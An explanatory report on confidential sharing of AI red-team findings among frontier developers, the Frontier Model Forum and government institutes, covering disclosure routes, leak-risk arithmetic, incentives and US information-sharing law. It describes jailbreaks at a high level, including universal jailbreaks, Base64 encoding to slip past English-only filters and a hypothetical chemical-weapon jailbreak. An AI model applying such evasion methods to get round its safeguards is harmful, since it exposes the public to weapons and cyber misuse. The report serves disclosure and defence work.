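# Confidential sharing of AI red-team findings among developers and government institutes

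## What red-team findings are and the routes by which they are shared

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws before someone malicious does. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, red-team their own systems, bring in outside experts to help, and give government institutes in the United States and Britain access for testing. The findings can be dangerous, because a description of a working attack can show others how to repeat it. Developers and institutes therefore often share findings with each other privately instead of publishing them.

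In a closed channel, findings go only to named recipients who have promised to keep them confidential. The best-known channel runs through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others link developers with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Outsiders seldom see what is shared, so it is hard for them to judge whether the secrecy makes AI systems safer.

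### What a finding contains

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as organised testing to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition and describes how the testing is done. Some testers write attacks by hand. Others use an AI model to generate attacks in bulk and software to grade the results. Many campaigns combine the two methods by automatically generating variants of prompts that people wrote.

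The most familiar kind of finding is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, and using classifiers (separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones). A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request. Other findings are about what a model is able to do, whether or not a safeguard fails. For example, scientists tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could draft protocols for biological experiments.

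Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI asks its testers to write up each finding in a set format, with the prompt and output (or the whole conversation), the domain, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Another developer receiving the finding would also want to know which safeguards were running and which failed. Testers sometimes work on early snapshots of a model with no safeguards, and those results can be obsolete by the time the model is released.

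The success rate also matters, because a jailbreak that works once in fifty tries is a different problem from one that works every time. In June 2026, a tester who had broken the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported that two more days of work had extended the attack to "sometimes" allow several steps of malicious tool use, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The seriousness of that finding depends largely on how often "sometimes" is. Reliability can also be measured by what it costs an attacker to achieve. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of getting dependable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models of that summer. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

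Developers have no settled way to compare the severity of two jailbreaks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with four components: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. On the last component, a technique that is already public gets the highest score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so the same prompt can be rated more severe once it leaks. This fairly reflects the risk, but it also suits a developer that wants its flaws to stay secret and low-rated. In November 2026, the FMF proposed a common rating, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared to CVSS, the standard severity score for software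 flaws.

Data on real attackers is shared through the same channels, although it comes from watching users rather than from red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists threat actors, attack vectors and technical indicators of attack among what its members exchange. Some of this material is also published. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven OpenAI reports on misuse of its models between February 2024 and June 2025. Reports of this kind cover terminated accounts and tactics such as phishing and malware development.

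### Why one developer's finding matters to another

If a developer published a jailbreak in full, its competitors could test the same prompts on their own models the same day. They could also expand the prompts into a larger test set. OpenAI did this with its own testers' prompts for the image generator DALL-E 3. It had GPT-4 write similar prompts and used the enlarged set as a repeatable test of whether the system refused or rewrote bad requests. But attackers could also use the published jailbreak immediately, while developers would need time to prepare a fix. Ahmad and colleagues count this among the hazards of red-teaming, because exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse.

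In ordinary software security the usual view is that responsible publication favours the defence, because defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. Anthropic endorses that view, while conceding that attackers do sometimes build exploits from public reports, or from the patch itself. How well it carries over to jailbreaks depends on how fast a developer can fix one, and here people disagree. Google has described the repair work as long-term and cross-disciplinary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers; Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, with mixed results.)

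A flaw in one model is often present in competitors' models too, because developers train on much the same public text and teach refusal by similar methods. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in variants of Base64, a scheme that turns ordinary words into strings of letters and digits. Any model with that skill would be vulnerable if its filter checked only plain English. But an attack that works on one model is far from certain to work on another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple, publicly known techniques yielded tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, which suggests that the other two were more resistant. A developer that hears of a competitor's jailbreak therefore has to test its own model, and for that it needs the actual prompts, which those who find them are reluctant to publish.

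### One jailbreak, five routes

In a hypothetical case, testers at developer A find that disguising a request in a certain way gets A's model to give detailed help with a chemical weapon in 60 of 100 attempts. One of them tries the disguise on the public chatbot of a rival, developer B, and it works in 35 of 100 attempts. The tester has probably broken B's terms of use, since such terms tend to forbid probing for harmful outputs. Developer A then decides what to do with the finding.

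If developer A keeps a finding in-house, its safety and security staff know about it within hours, and their employment contracts require them to keep it confidential. A patches its own model, but developer B learns nothing until its own testers or an attacker find the same trick. An example may appear months later in A's system card, the document developers publish alongside a new model, but by then it is little use to B as a warning.

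Confidentiality terms can also stop outside researchers from sharing findings. If a freelance researcher had found the jailbreak through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reports of flaws, a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) would probably have applied. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing them without consent, even after they are resolved, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such terms do not clearly allow the researcher to tell B.

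**If the finding is sent to B,** B knows the same day and nobody else does. The duty of confidence is whatever the two companies have agreed, which might be a signed contract or only courtesy between their security teams. Finding someone to tell can be harder. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have had to rely on personal contacts to reach the right people. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A large developer presumably has better contacts. The terms can also be looser, as in Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, where anyone may submit without an NDA, tell other affected developers,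 and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

If A and B both belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), A can share the jailbreak through the Forum's exchange. B then learns of it, and the other members may too. The agreement is voluntary, so A chooses when to share. Recipients may use the material only for listed safety and security purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum has six members, and developers outside it, such as SpaceXAI, receive nothing by this route. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The Open Secure AI Alliance also intends to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic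 Threat Intel Sharing*.

A **briefs a government institute**, such as CAISI or UK AISI, perhaps before A's model is on sale if the institute already has early access for testing. B finds out about the jailbreak only if the institute passes the warning on, and whether it may do so depends on its agreement with A. The institute cannot order either company to fix anything. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of these bodies.

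Other parts of a government do have such powers, and a finding can reach them directly. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by SiliconANGLE, Amazon's researchers used Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to obtain "information that could be used in cyberattacks", and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary and other officials about it. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) carried a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week. On 12 June the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in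 real time. The controls stayed in place until 30 June. It is uncertain how much Amazon's call contributed to them. Both companies were FMF members, so they already had a closed channel between them when Jassy called the officials.

In **coordinated disclosure**, company A tells company B about a flaw, both repair their models, and then A publishes. The duty of confidence is a temporary embargo, traditionally lasting a few months. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body at the Software Engineering Institute, has run this process for ordinary software since 1988. It takes in reports, coordinates fixes among all the affected companies and publishes advisories afterwards, so that no single company can keep a flaw secret permanently. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports of AI flaws into the same process.

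If A publishes after its own fix but before B's, attackers can use the finding against B. A can also choose how much to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the embargo ends, while the full prompts and harmful outputs stay confidential. A can combine routes too, for example by telling B and an institute on the same day and the public later.

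### Sharing, reporting and response

At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguished three activities that people in the field often treat as one. The table follows the FMF's workshop slides (2026).

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning together, preventing harm | Giving authorities awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
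| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Two-way or many-way | One-way, typically from company to authority | Two-way or many-way |

Passing on A's jailbreak is information sharing as long as only testers have used it. If a criminal then uses it on B's model and causes harm serious enough to meet a legal definition of an incident, B must report the incident to the designated authority, even if A never told B about the jailbreak. The work B's engineers then do, closing accounts and tightening classifiers, is incident response.

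The FMF takes no part in mandatory incident reporting and wants it kept separate from voluntary sharing. It argues that companies would share less if joining an exchange exposed them to reporting duties. It also thinks that near-misses usually belong in the voluntary channel. The first point is plausible, but the FMF could be expected to make it because its members would bear those duties. The drawback of the second is that a regulator would learn of a near-miss only if a company chose to mention it. Separating the two channels also doesn't limit what a government does with information it receives. Amazon's call appears to be voluntary sharing by these definitions, yet a binding order followed within days.

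### Where the arrangements came from

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The second of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards".

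Under that heading, the companies committed firmly only to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and best practices. That forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information on emerging threats, "such as attempts to circumvent safeguards", but the text set no deadline for sharing any particular finding. Under another commitment, companies were to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of adversarial testing, but could withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be irresponsible.

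Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) the same month. In their joint announcement, hosted by Anthropic, they promised "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies and governments, modelled on responsible disclosure in cybersecurity. The members signed an agreement among themselves twenty months later, in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of prior work with the firms' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope.

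Government involvement began in November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, now called UK AISI and CAISI. On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced its first agreements with developers, separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, so from the start officials in both governments could see findings about an American company's model.

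## Arguments about who should receive which findings

Each extra recipient of a red-team finding might help to fix the flaw but might also leak it, and which effect is larger depends on the finding. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine this. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back was futile. Critics of OpenAI borrowed many of their arguments from computer security.

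Shevlane and Dafoe argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a method but couldn't have discovered it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it, whether a good fix exists and how hard the fix is to distribute. Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders because a patch often takes a few weeks to write, closes the hole completely and installs itself over the internet. Flaws in physical locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to get rid of the master-key system.

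Jailbreaks fall between these cases. A developer that hosts its own model can change its filters and protect every user at once, much as a website can. But nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a jailbreak of an open-weight model is closer to the master key. The fix may also be partial, because a filter trained to catch one disguise can miss the next. Secrecy also delays attackers less when a jailbreak combines simple public techniques, like those Barton-Cooper and Gleave used, than when it relies on an unusual attack, because attackers are more likely to find the simple combination themselves.

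Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in ordinary software. They were considering research and models, so their conclusion applies only partly to jailbreaks. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and argue that a researcher should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt.

### Sending different information to different recipients

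A developer can send some of what it knows to one group and the rest to another. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose dividing the information by subject.

| Subject | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and methods, computing power, upcoming training runs | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Red-team results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Government, other developers, independent experts |
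| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, screening of staff and customers | Government, other developers, independent experts |

Under this scheme, developer A in the earlier hypothetical case would send its chemical-weapon jailbreak to developer B, officials and outside specialists. B could use it to revise its safety policies, emergency plans and customer screening. Officials could propose further tests or write better-informed rules. The specialists would advise both, especially in fields where the government lacks expertise. A chemist, for example, could judge whether the model's instructions would work. Only the government would learn how A trained the model, because rivals could copy its methods.

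Kolt and colleagues would let developers share findings with a wider group than the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, whose recipients are six competing firms. They also demand more of the recipients. Besides tight information security, they want officials to have technical competence, legal authority and independence, a combination they call a new "muscle" for governments. Their possible US recipients include the institute now called CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. A developer that remembers the events of June 2026 might be willing to brief the institute but hesitate to brief the bureau. The proposal lets developers choose among agencies, but a developer can't be sure that one agency won't tell another.

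Kolt and colleagues concede that the boundary between subjects is hard to draw. A technique for making a model follow instructions, for example, is both a safeguard and a commercial asset. In their biology examples, evaluations of how well a model designs experiments go only to the government and results on whether it can help make a dangerous pathogen go to all three groups, but one test could easily measure both.

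To protect reputations, developers and experts could receive anonymised reports while the government saw the developers' names. Anonymity would offer little protection in practice, since the tests can reveal the developer and there are few frontier developers. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which may help explain why the proposal is careful about trade secrets. The paper does not report a trial of the proposal.

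### Passing findings to foreign institutes

An institute that holds a developer's finding has to decide whether foreign governments may see it. In November 2024, government institutes from several countries formed an international network and promised to share test results and tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tries to define what sharing is appropriate for the UK and US institutes, the two closest to the frontier developers.

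The procedure starts with information that would be useful to share, because it builds agreement, trust or the other institutes' capacity. An official then asks two questions:

1. Could it include sensitive or proprietary material?
2. If it leaked, could it advance capabilities research or increase national security risks?

If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the information goes in a tier called "No Brainers", which the institute shares with the network by default. One example is a definition of what counts as an AI incident. If the answer to either question is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institute keeps it from the network for now but might give it to a close ally. This tier includes the results of testing a model before its release. If the answers are unclear, the information falls into a "Gray Area" and officials decide case by case. Detailed test methods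 are an example, since other institutes could use them to run more tests, but a malicious actor could use them to draw out the dangerous capabilities being tested.

Results from pre-release testing move from the High Trust tier to the Gray Area once the model is on sale, because a leak would no longer reveal an unreleased product to competitors. A jailbreak's working prompts would probably stay in the top tier until the developer had fixed the flaw, even after the model's release, because a leak would help people misuse the model.

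Much of the case for caution rests on keeping developers' trust. Thurnherr argues that if an institute passes on proprietary information too freely, companies may stop providing it and become less willing to help write standards. An institute without legal powers can't compel them to share information, and may not even know what to ask for. The argument is strong as long as access is voluntary, and Thurnherr accepts that it would weaken if institutes gained powers to demand information. But restricting sharing to keep developers' trust also gives them a say over which governments learn about dangers that may reach those governments' citizens. It also weakens the science, because institutes can't check each other's results without seeing them.

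The tiers are based on Thurnherr's judgement about broad categories, and the paper describes them as provisional. The two questions cover whether a leak could do harm, but not how likely a leak is or how much good the recipient would do with the information. A finding therefore gets the same answer whether the benefit of sharing it is small or huge.

### How the chance of a leak grows with the circle

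A simple calculation brings those quantities in. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose each of *n* recipients leaks a finding independently with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each recipient independently has a 2% chance (*q*) of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with 6 recipients and 70% with 60. The example assumes that a leak causes 20 units of harm and that each recipient prevents some harm by improving its own defences or helping others improve theirs.

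| Circle | Chance of a leak | Harm prevented | Expected harm from a leak | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 recipients adding 0.5 each | 11% | 3.0 | 2.3 | +0.7 |
| The same 6, plus 54 adding 0.05 each | 70% | 5.7 | 14.0 | −8.3 |
| 60 recipients adding 0.5 each | 70% | 30.0 | 14.0 | +16.0 |

The small circle does slightly more good than harm. Adding 54 recipients turns that gain into a loss if they contribute little, but makes it far larger if each contributes as much as one of the original six. So the case for a small circle depends on how much the outsiders add. In this example, the large circle matches the small one if each outsider adds about 0.22 units, a little under half of what an insider adds. A later section discusses the evidence on how much outside researchers contribute.

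A medium-sized circle of recipients can be the worst choice. The seventh recipient increases the expected harm by 0.35 units, but the sixtieth increases it by only 0.12, because the finding has probably leaked by then. If each outsider adds 0.25 units of benefit, the net benefit is +0.7 with 6 recipients, −0.1 with 20 and +2.5 with 60. Under these assumptions, the net benefit of an exchange that lets in a few more members at a time could fall before it rises.

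The model omits the possibility that attackers find the flaw themselves, which would reduce the damage from a leak. If there is a 50% chance that they already have it, the expected harm from a leak halves and the loss in the second row shrinks from 8.3 to 1.3. The model also omits differences in how likely recipients are to leak, and choosing recipients well can matter more than limiting their number. Adding one careless recipient with a 30% chance of leaking to the careful six raises the total risk to 38%, about the same as with 24 careful recipients.

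Once the affected developers have fixed a flaw in their models, a leak does much less than 20 units of harm, so sharing the finding more widely carries less risk. This favours telling a few recipients at first and many later, as in coordinated disclosure. It doesn't support keeping a finding secret permanently after the repair, unless the same prompts still work on other models or attackers could learn from them how to write new ones.

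### Why a developer may keep a finding to itself

The calculation adds up everyone's gains, but the developer that found the flaw decides whether to share it, and most of the gains go to others. The developer pays for staff time and legal review and risks embarrassment if the finding leaks, while its rivals get a warning for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this a classic free-rider problem for firms that consider only their own interests.

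Suppose, again only for illustration, that there are six developers, that the sender loses 2 units by sharing a finding, and that the finding is worth 1 unit to each of the other five. If each developer shares one finding, each loses 2 units and receives 5, for a net gain of 3. A developer that keeps quiet while the rest share gains 5. Each developer therefore does better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do, but if all six keep quiet, none of them gains anything.

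Kolt and colleagues propose changing the payoffs with a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. In the example, keeping quiet would then yield 0 and sharing would yield 3. They also suggest that developers pay a bond at the start and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The promise to take part is partly meant to reassure each firm that its competitors will run the same business risks.

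A reciprocity rule, which requires members to share findings to receive them, has two weaknesses. Nobody outside a company knows what its testers found, so a member can share its least useful jailbreaks and withhold the rest. A points system for contributions would encourage it to send more minor findings. The rule also shuts out new developers with few testers and weak safeguards, which have little to offer and need the warnings most. If a flaw leaked before such a developer had been told about it, the public would be harmed through its unfixed system.

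In the example, a rival's gain does not harm the sender, but competition can make the incentive worse. If customers choose the AI model that seems safest, a developer may prefer that its competitor's flaw stay unfixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a related problem in which each company counts only its own share of a shared danger but keeps the full benefit of moving first. With three companies, removing the commercial contest closed 39% of the gap between racing and coordinating if the model had already corrected for the shared danger, and over 90% if it had not. The model concerns the pace of research, so it is only an analogy for sharing, but it suggests that firms could value each other's safety properly and still have reasons to compete in harmful ways.

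Developers also have selfish reasons to share. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring public distrust and tighter rules on all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did for nuclear power. American nuclear operators responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they inspect and criticise each other's plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible "germ" of such a body, with "a very long way to go", and suggests that holding the industry collectively liable for catastrophic losses would make members more aware of their common interest. But companies with a common interest in avoiding disaster can still be tempted to let others do the work. Much of the harm from a jailbreak would also fall on people who are neither developers nor customers, which the *International AI Safety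 Report 2026* (2026) gives as a reason why companies may invest too little in reducing harms.

Developers are reluctant to share findings partly because they worry that working together will attract scrutiny from competition regulators. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that governments create specific ways for developers to collaborate on safety.

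### Proposals for a dedicated AI exchange

Several proposals would create one permanent organisation to provide these incentives and protections. Most are modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body through which firms in one sector, such as banking or energy, share information about security threats. ISACs have a mixed record, covered in the next section.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC. They name its members:

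- the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
- the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which run the data centres
- the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)

Companies would send the agencies incident reports, details of new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The agencies would supply profiles of attackers, evidence linking attacks to particular adversaries, unpublished software flaws and live alerts. The best argument for admitting the government is that no company can collect the agencies' intelligence itself. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) makes a similar case for a joint "threat fusion center" and sees the greatest need in biology, where real attacks are rare, information about them is highly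 classified and there is no established channel to industry.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a centre that would include major companies that use AI as well as those that build it. It would collect incidents, near misses and lessons from daily operations, and could also run shared response plans and bring together analysts from different companies. They prioritise speed over completeness because a flaw found today may be irrelevant in a few months. To deter free riders, they suggest membership fees, expected contributions and reporting duties tied to the benefits of access. They also warn that the centre would attract attackers because it would hold everyone's unfixed flaws in one place. The leak calculation above also omits this risk, since it counts leaks by recipients and assumes that the channel is secure.

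More than 20 leaders from industry, government and research helped rank the paper's priorities, and information sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking is informed opinion and doesn't show that an exchange would work. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers. The disclosure statement gives examples of recommendations that could bring Irregular business, and information sharing is not among them.

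The two papers find different gaps in the Frontier Model Forum. Banerjee and Aarne object that it has no government participation and lacks the legal protection members would need to share competitively sensitive information. For example, they say existing antitrust protections may not cover data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. The Forum already lists data poisoning among the vulnerabilities its exchange handles, so legal doubt has not excluded the subject, though it may limit the detail members share. Gekker and colleagues call the Forum partial infrastructure, with too few participants, too little depth on security and too little structured day-to-day sharing. Adding participants would raise the risk of a leak. At the same illustrative 2% leak rate per organisation, the dozen organisations on Banerjee and Aarne's list would have a 22%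 chance of a leak, about twice that of the Forum's six.

Under the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security is to lead an AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the centre is meant for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, such as power and banking, and leaves out the companies that build frontier models. Such a centre could warn a hospital about AI-assisted hackers without ever passing information about a jailbreak from one developer to another.

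IT-ISAC, the IT industry's existing information-sharing centre, considers a separate centre for AI unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one tool among many, that phishing has no ISAC of its own, and that the government can already pass on intelligence through existing centres. IT-ISAC would lose influence to a new body, but the argument is sound for attacks that merely use AI. It is weaker for jailbreaks, which are flaws in the AI product itself and need the attention of a few specialised teams. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects to government control. It contends that government-run clearinghouses have failed to deliver timely, useful information, and that the one in a 2026 executive order would mainly extend state power over AI.

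Progress has been slow. In February 2026 a CISA official said the AI-ISAC was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July the White House announced a separate group to bring AI developers and essential service providers together over cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). By November the White House had an AI task force, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that public discussion of it did not mention CISA. Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

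Industry has meanwhile proposed sharing findings among a much larger group. More than 120 organisations back the planned Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened its draft to public comment on 4 August. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would report incidents and near misses confidentially and warn affected organisations by set deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. Muncaster writes that the draft covers both open and proprietary systems and would let no single vendor control the findings.

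If all 120 recipients got every finding, a 2% leak rate per recipient would make a leak 91% likely. SAFE's draft avoids some of that risk because only affected organisations would hear about an incident, while everyone could later get tests, detection rules and advice drawn from it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar split for government-led red-team exercises, with the full results classified and anonymised lessons going to the participating companies. This works well when a general lesson is enough to act on, but less well for a jailbreak, where other developers need the prompts themselves.

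## What older threat-sharing systems show

American banks have shared confidential reports of attacks since 1999, when they set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). They had much the same problem as AI developers do now. An attack that works on one bank will probably work on another, but a bank that admits it was attacked may lose customers to its competitors.

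### How an ISAC handles a report

Suppose staff at a bank receive emails that lead to a fake login page. The report passes through four steps.

1. **Submission.** The bank's security team sends the ISAC the sender's address, the web address of the fake page and a digital fingerprint of any malicious attachment. It can ask to stay anonymous.
2. **Removal of identifying details.** The ISAC takes out the bank's name if asked, along with anything about customers that other banks don't need.
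3. **Grading.** The report gets a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling convention that security teams use worldwide. Red means only the named individuals may see it. Amber allows recipients to tell colleagues and clients who need to know, green allows them to tell the wider security community, and clear allows publication.
4. **Distribution.** Other members receive an alert, or a machine-readable file that their security software can use to block the addresses automatically.

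The US government runs a similar service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Software checks each submission for personal data and sends doubtful cases to an analyst. CISA then hides the source and passes the information on. It expects federal recipients to respect the colour labels, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The labels are instructions, so they can't physically stop a recipient from forwarding a report.

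Banks also get information that they couldn't collect themselves. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines the findings of several departments' inspectors general, describes how the Treasury provides it. One of its offices takes intelligence about threats to the financial sector, rewrites it at an unclassified level, has the Treasury's intelligence staff verify it and sends it to the industry. In May 2024 the Treasury added an automated feed for financial institutions.

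### Antitrust fears and the 2015 Act

By 2014 some companies were reluctant to share threat information with competitors because their lawyers had warned that it might raise antitrust concerns. In April of that year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement saying that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

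The statement did not fully reassure companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that guidance from federal agencies doesn't protect a company from private lawsuits or claims under state law. Twenty months later, in December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", although it is separate from the agency CISA. The Act gives companies five main protections when they follow its rules:

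- **Antitrust.** Exchanging threat information, or helping another company with it, for a cybersecurity purpose does not violate the antitrust laws.
- **Liability.** People can't successfully sue a company for sharing the information or for monitoring its systems to collect it. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) notes that this shield doesn't extend to operating defensive measures.
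- **Public records.** The government does not have to release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, as Inside Privacy explains.
- **Legal privilege.** A company that shares a document under the Act can still keep it out of court if it was privileged before.
- **Regulation.** The Act limits how far the government can use the information to take enforcement action.

In return, companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat. The Just Security article suggests that the antitrust clause may have changed little about what was legal, but made the law much clearer. Its writers helped develop a 2026 bill for AI modelled on the Act, so they have a reason to present the Act as a success. Still, their point is plausible, because a security engineer who wants to warn a competitor today can't wait for a lawyer to analyse each exchange.

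The protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) sets out the definition of an indicator, which is information that describes or identifies:

- malicious reconnaissance, meaning attempts to gather technical information about a weakness
- methods of defeating a security control
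- security vulnerabilities
- methods of exploiting a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access
- malicious remote control of computers
- the actual or potential harm from a threat
- any other attribute of a threat that the law allows people to disclose

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat roughly as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system, so it may cover only some jailbreaks, even though a jailbreak looks like a method of defeating a security control. A prompt that makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files would probably qualify. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain a chemical weapon fits the definition less clearly, because the chatbot's computers and data may be unharmed and the danger comes from what the user does with the answer. A Just Security article concludes that the Act doesn't cover current AI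 risks. That may be too sweeping for cyber jailbreaks, but a cautious company lawyer could easily reach the same view.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress had doubts about the powers in the Act, so it set them to expire on 30 September 2025 (Lawfare, 2025). It did not renew the Act in time, and the Act lapsed. On 12 November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Congress missed that deadline too, and on 3 February the president signed another extension, to 30 September 2026.

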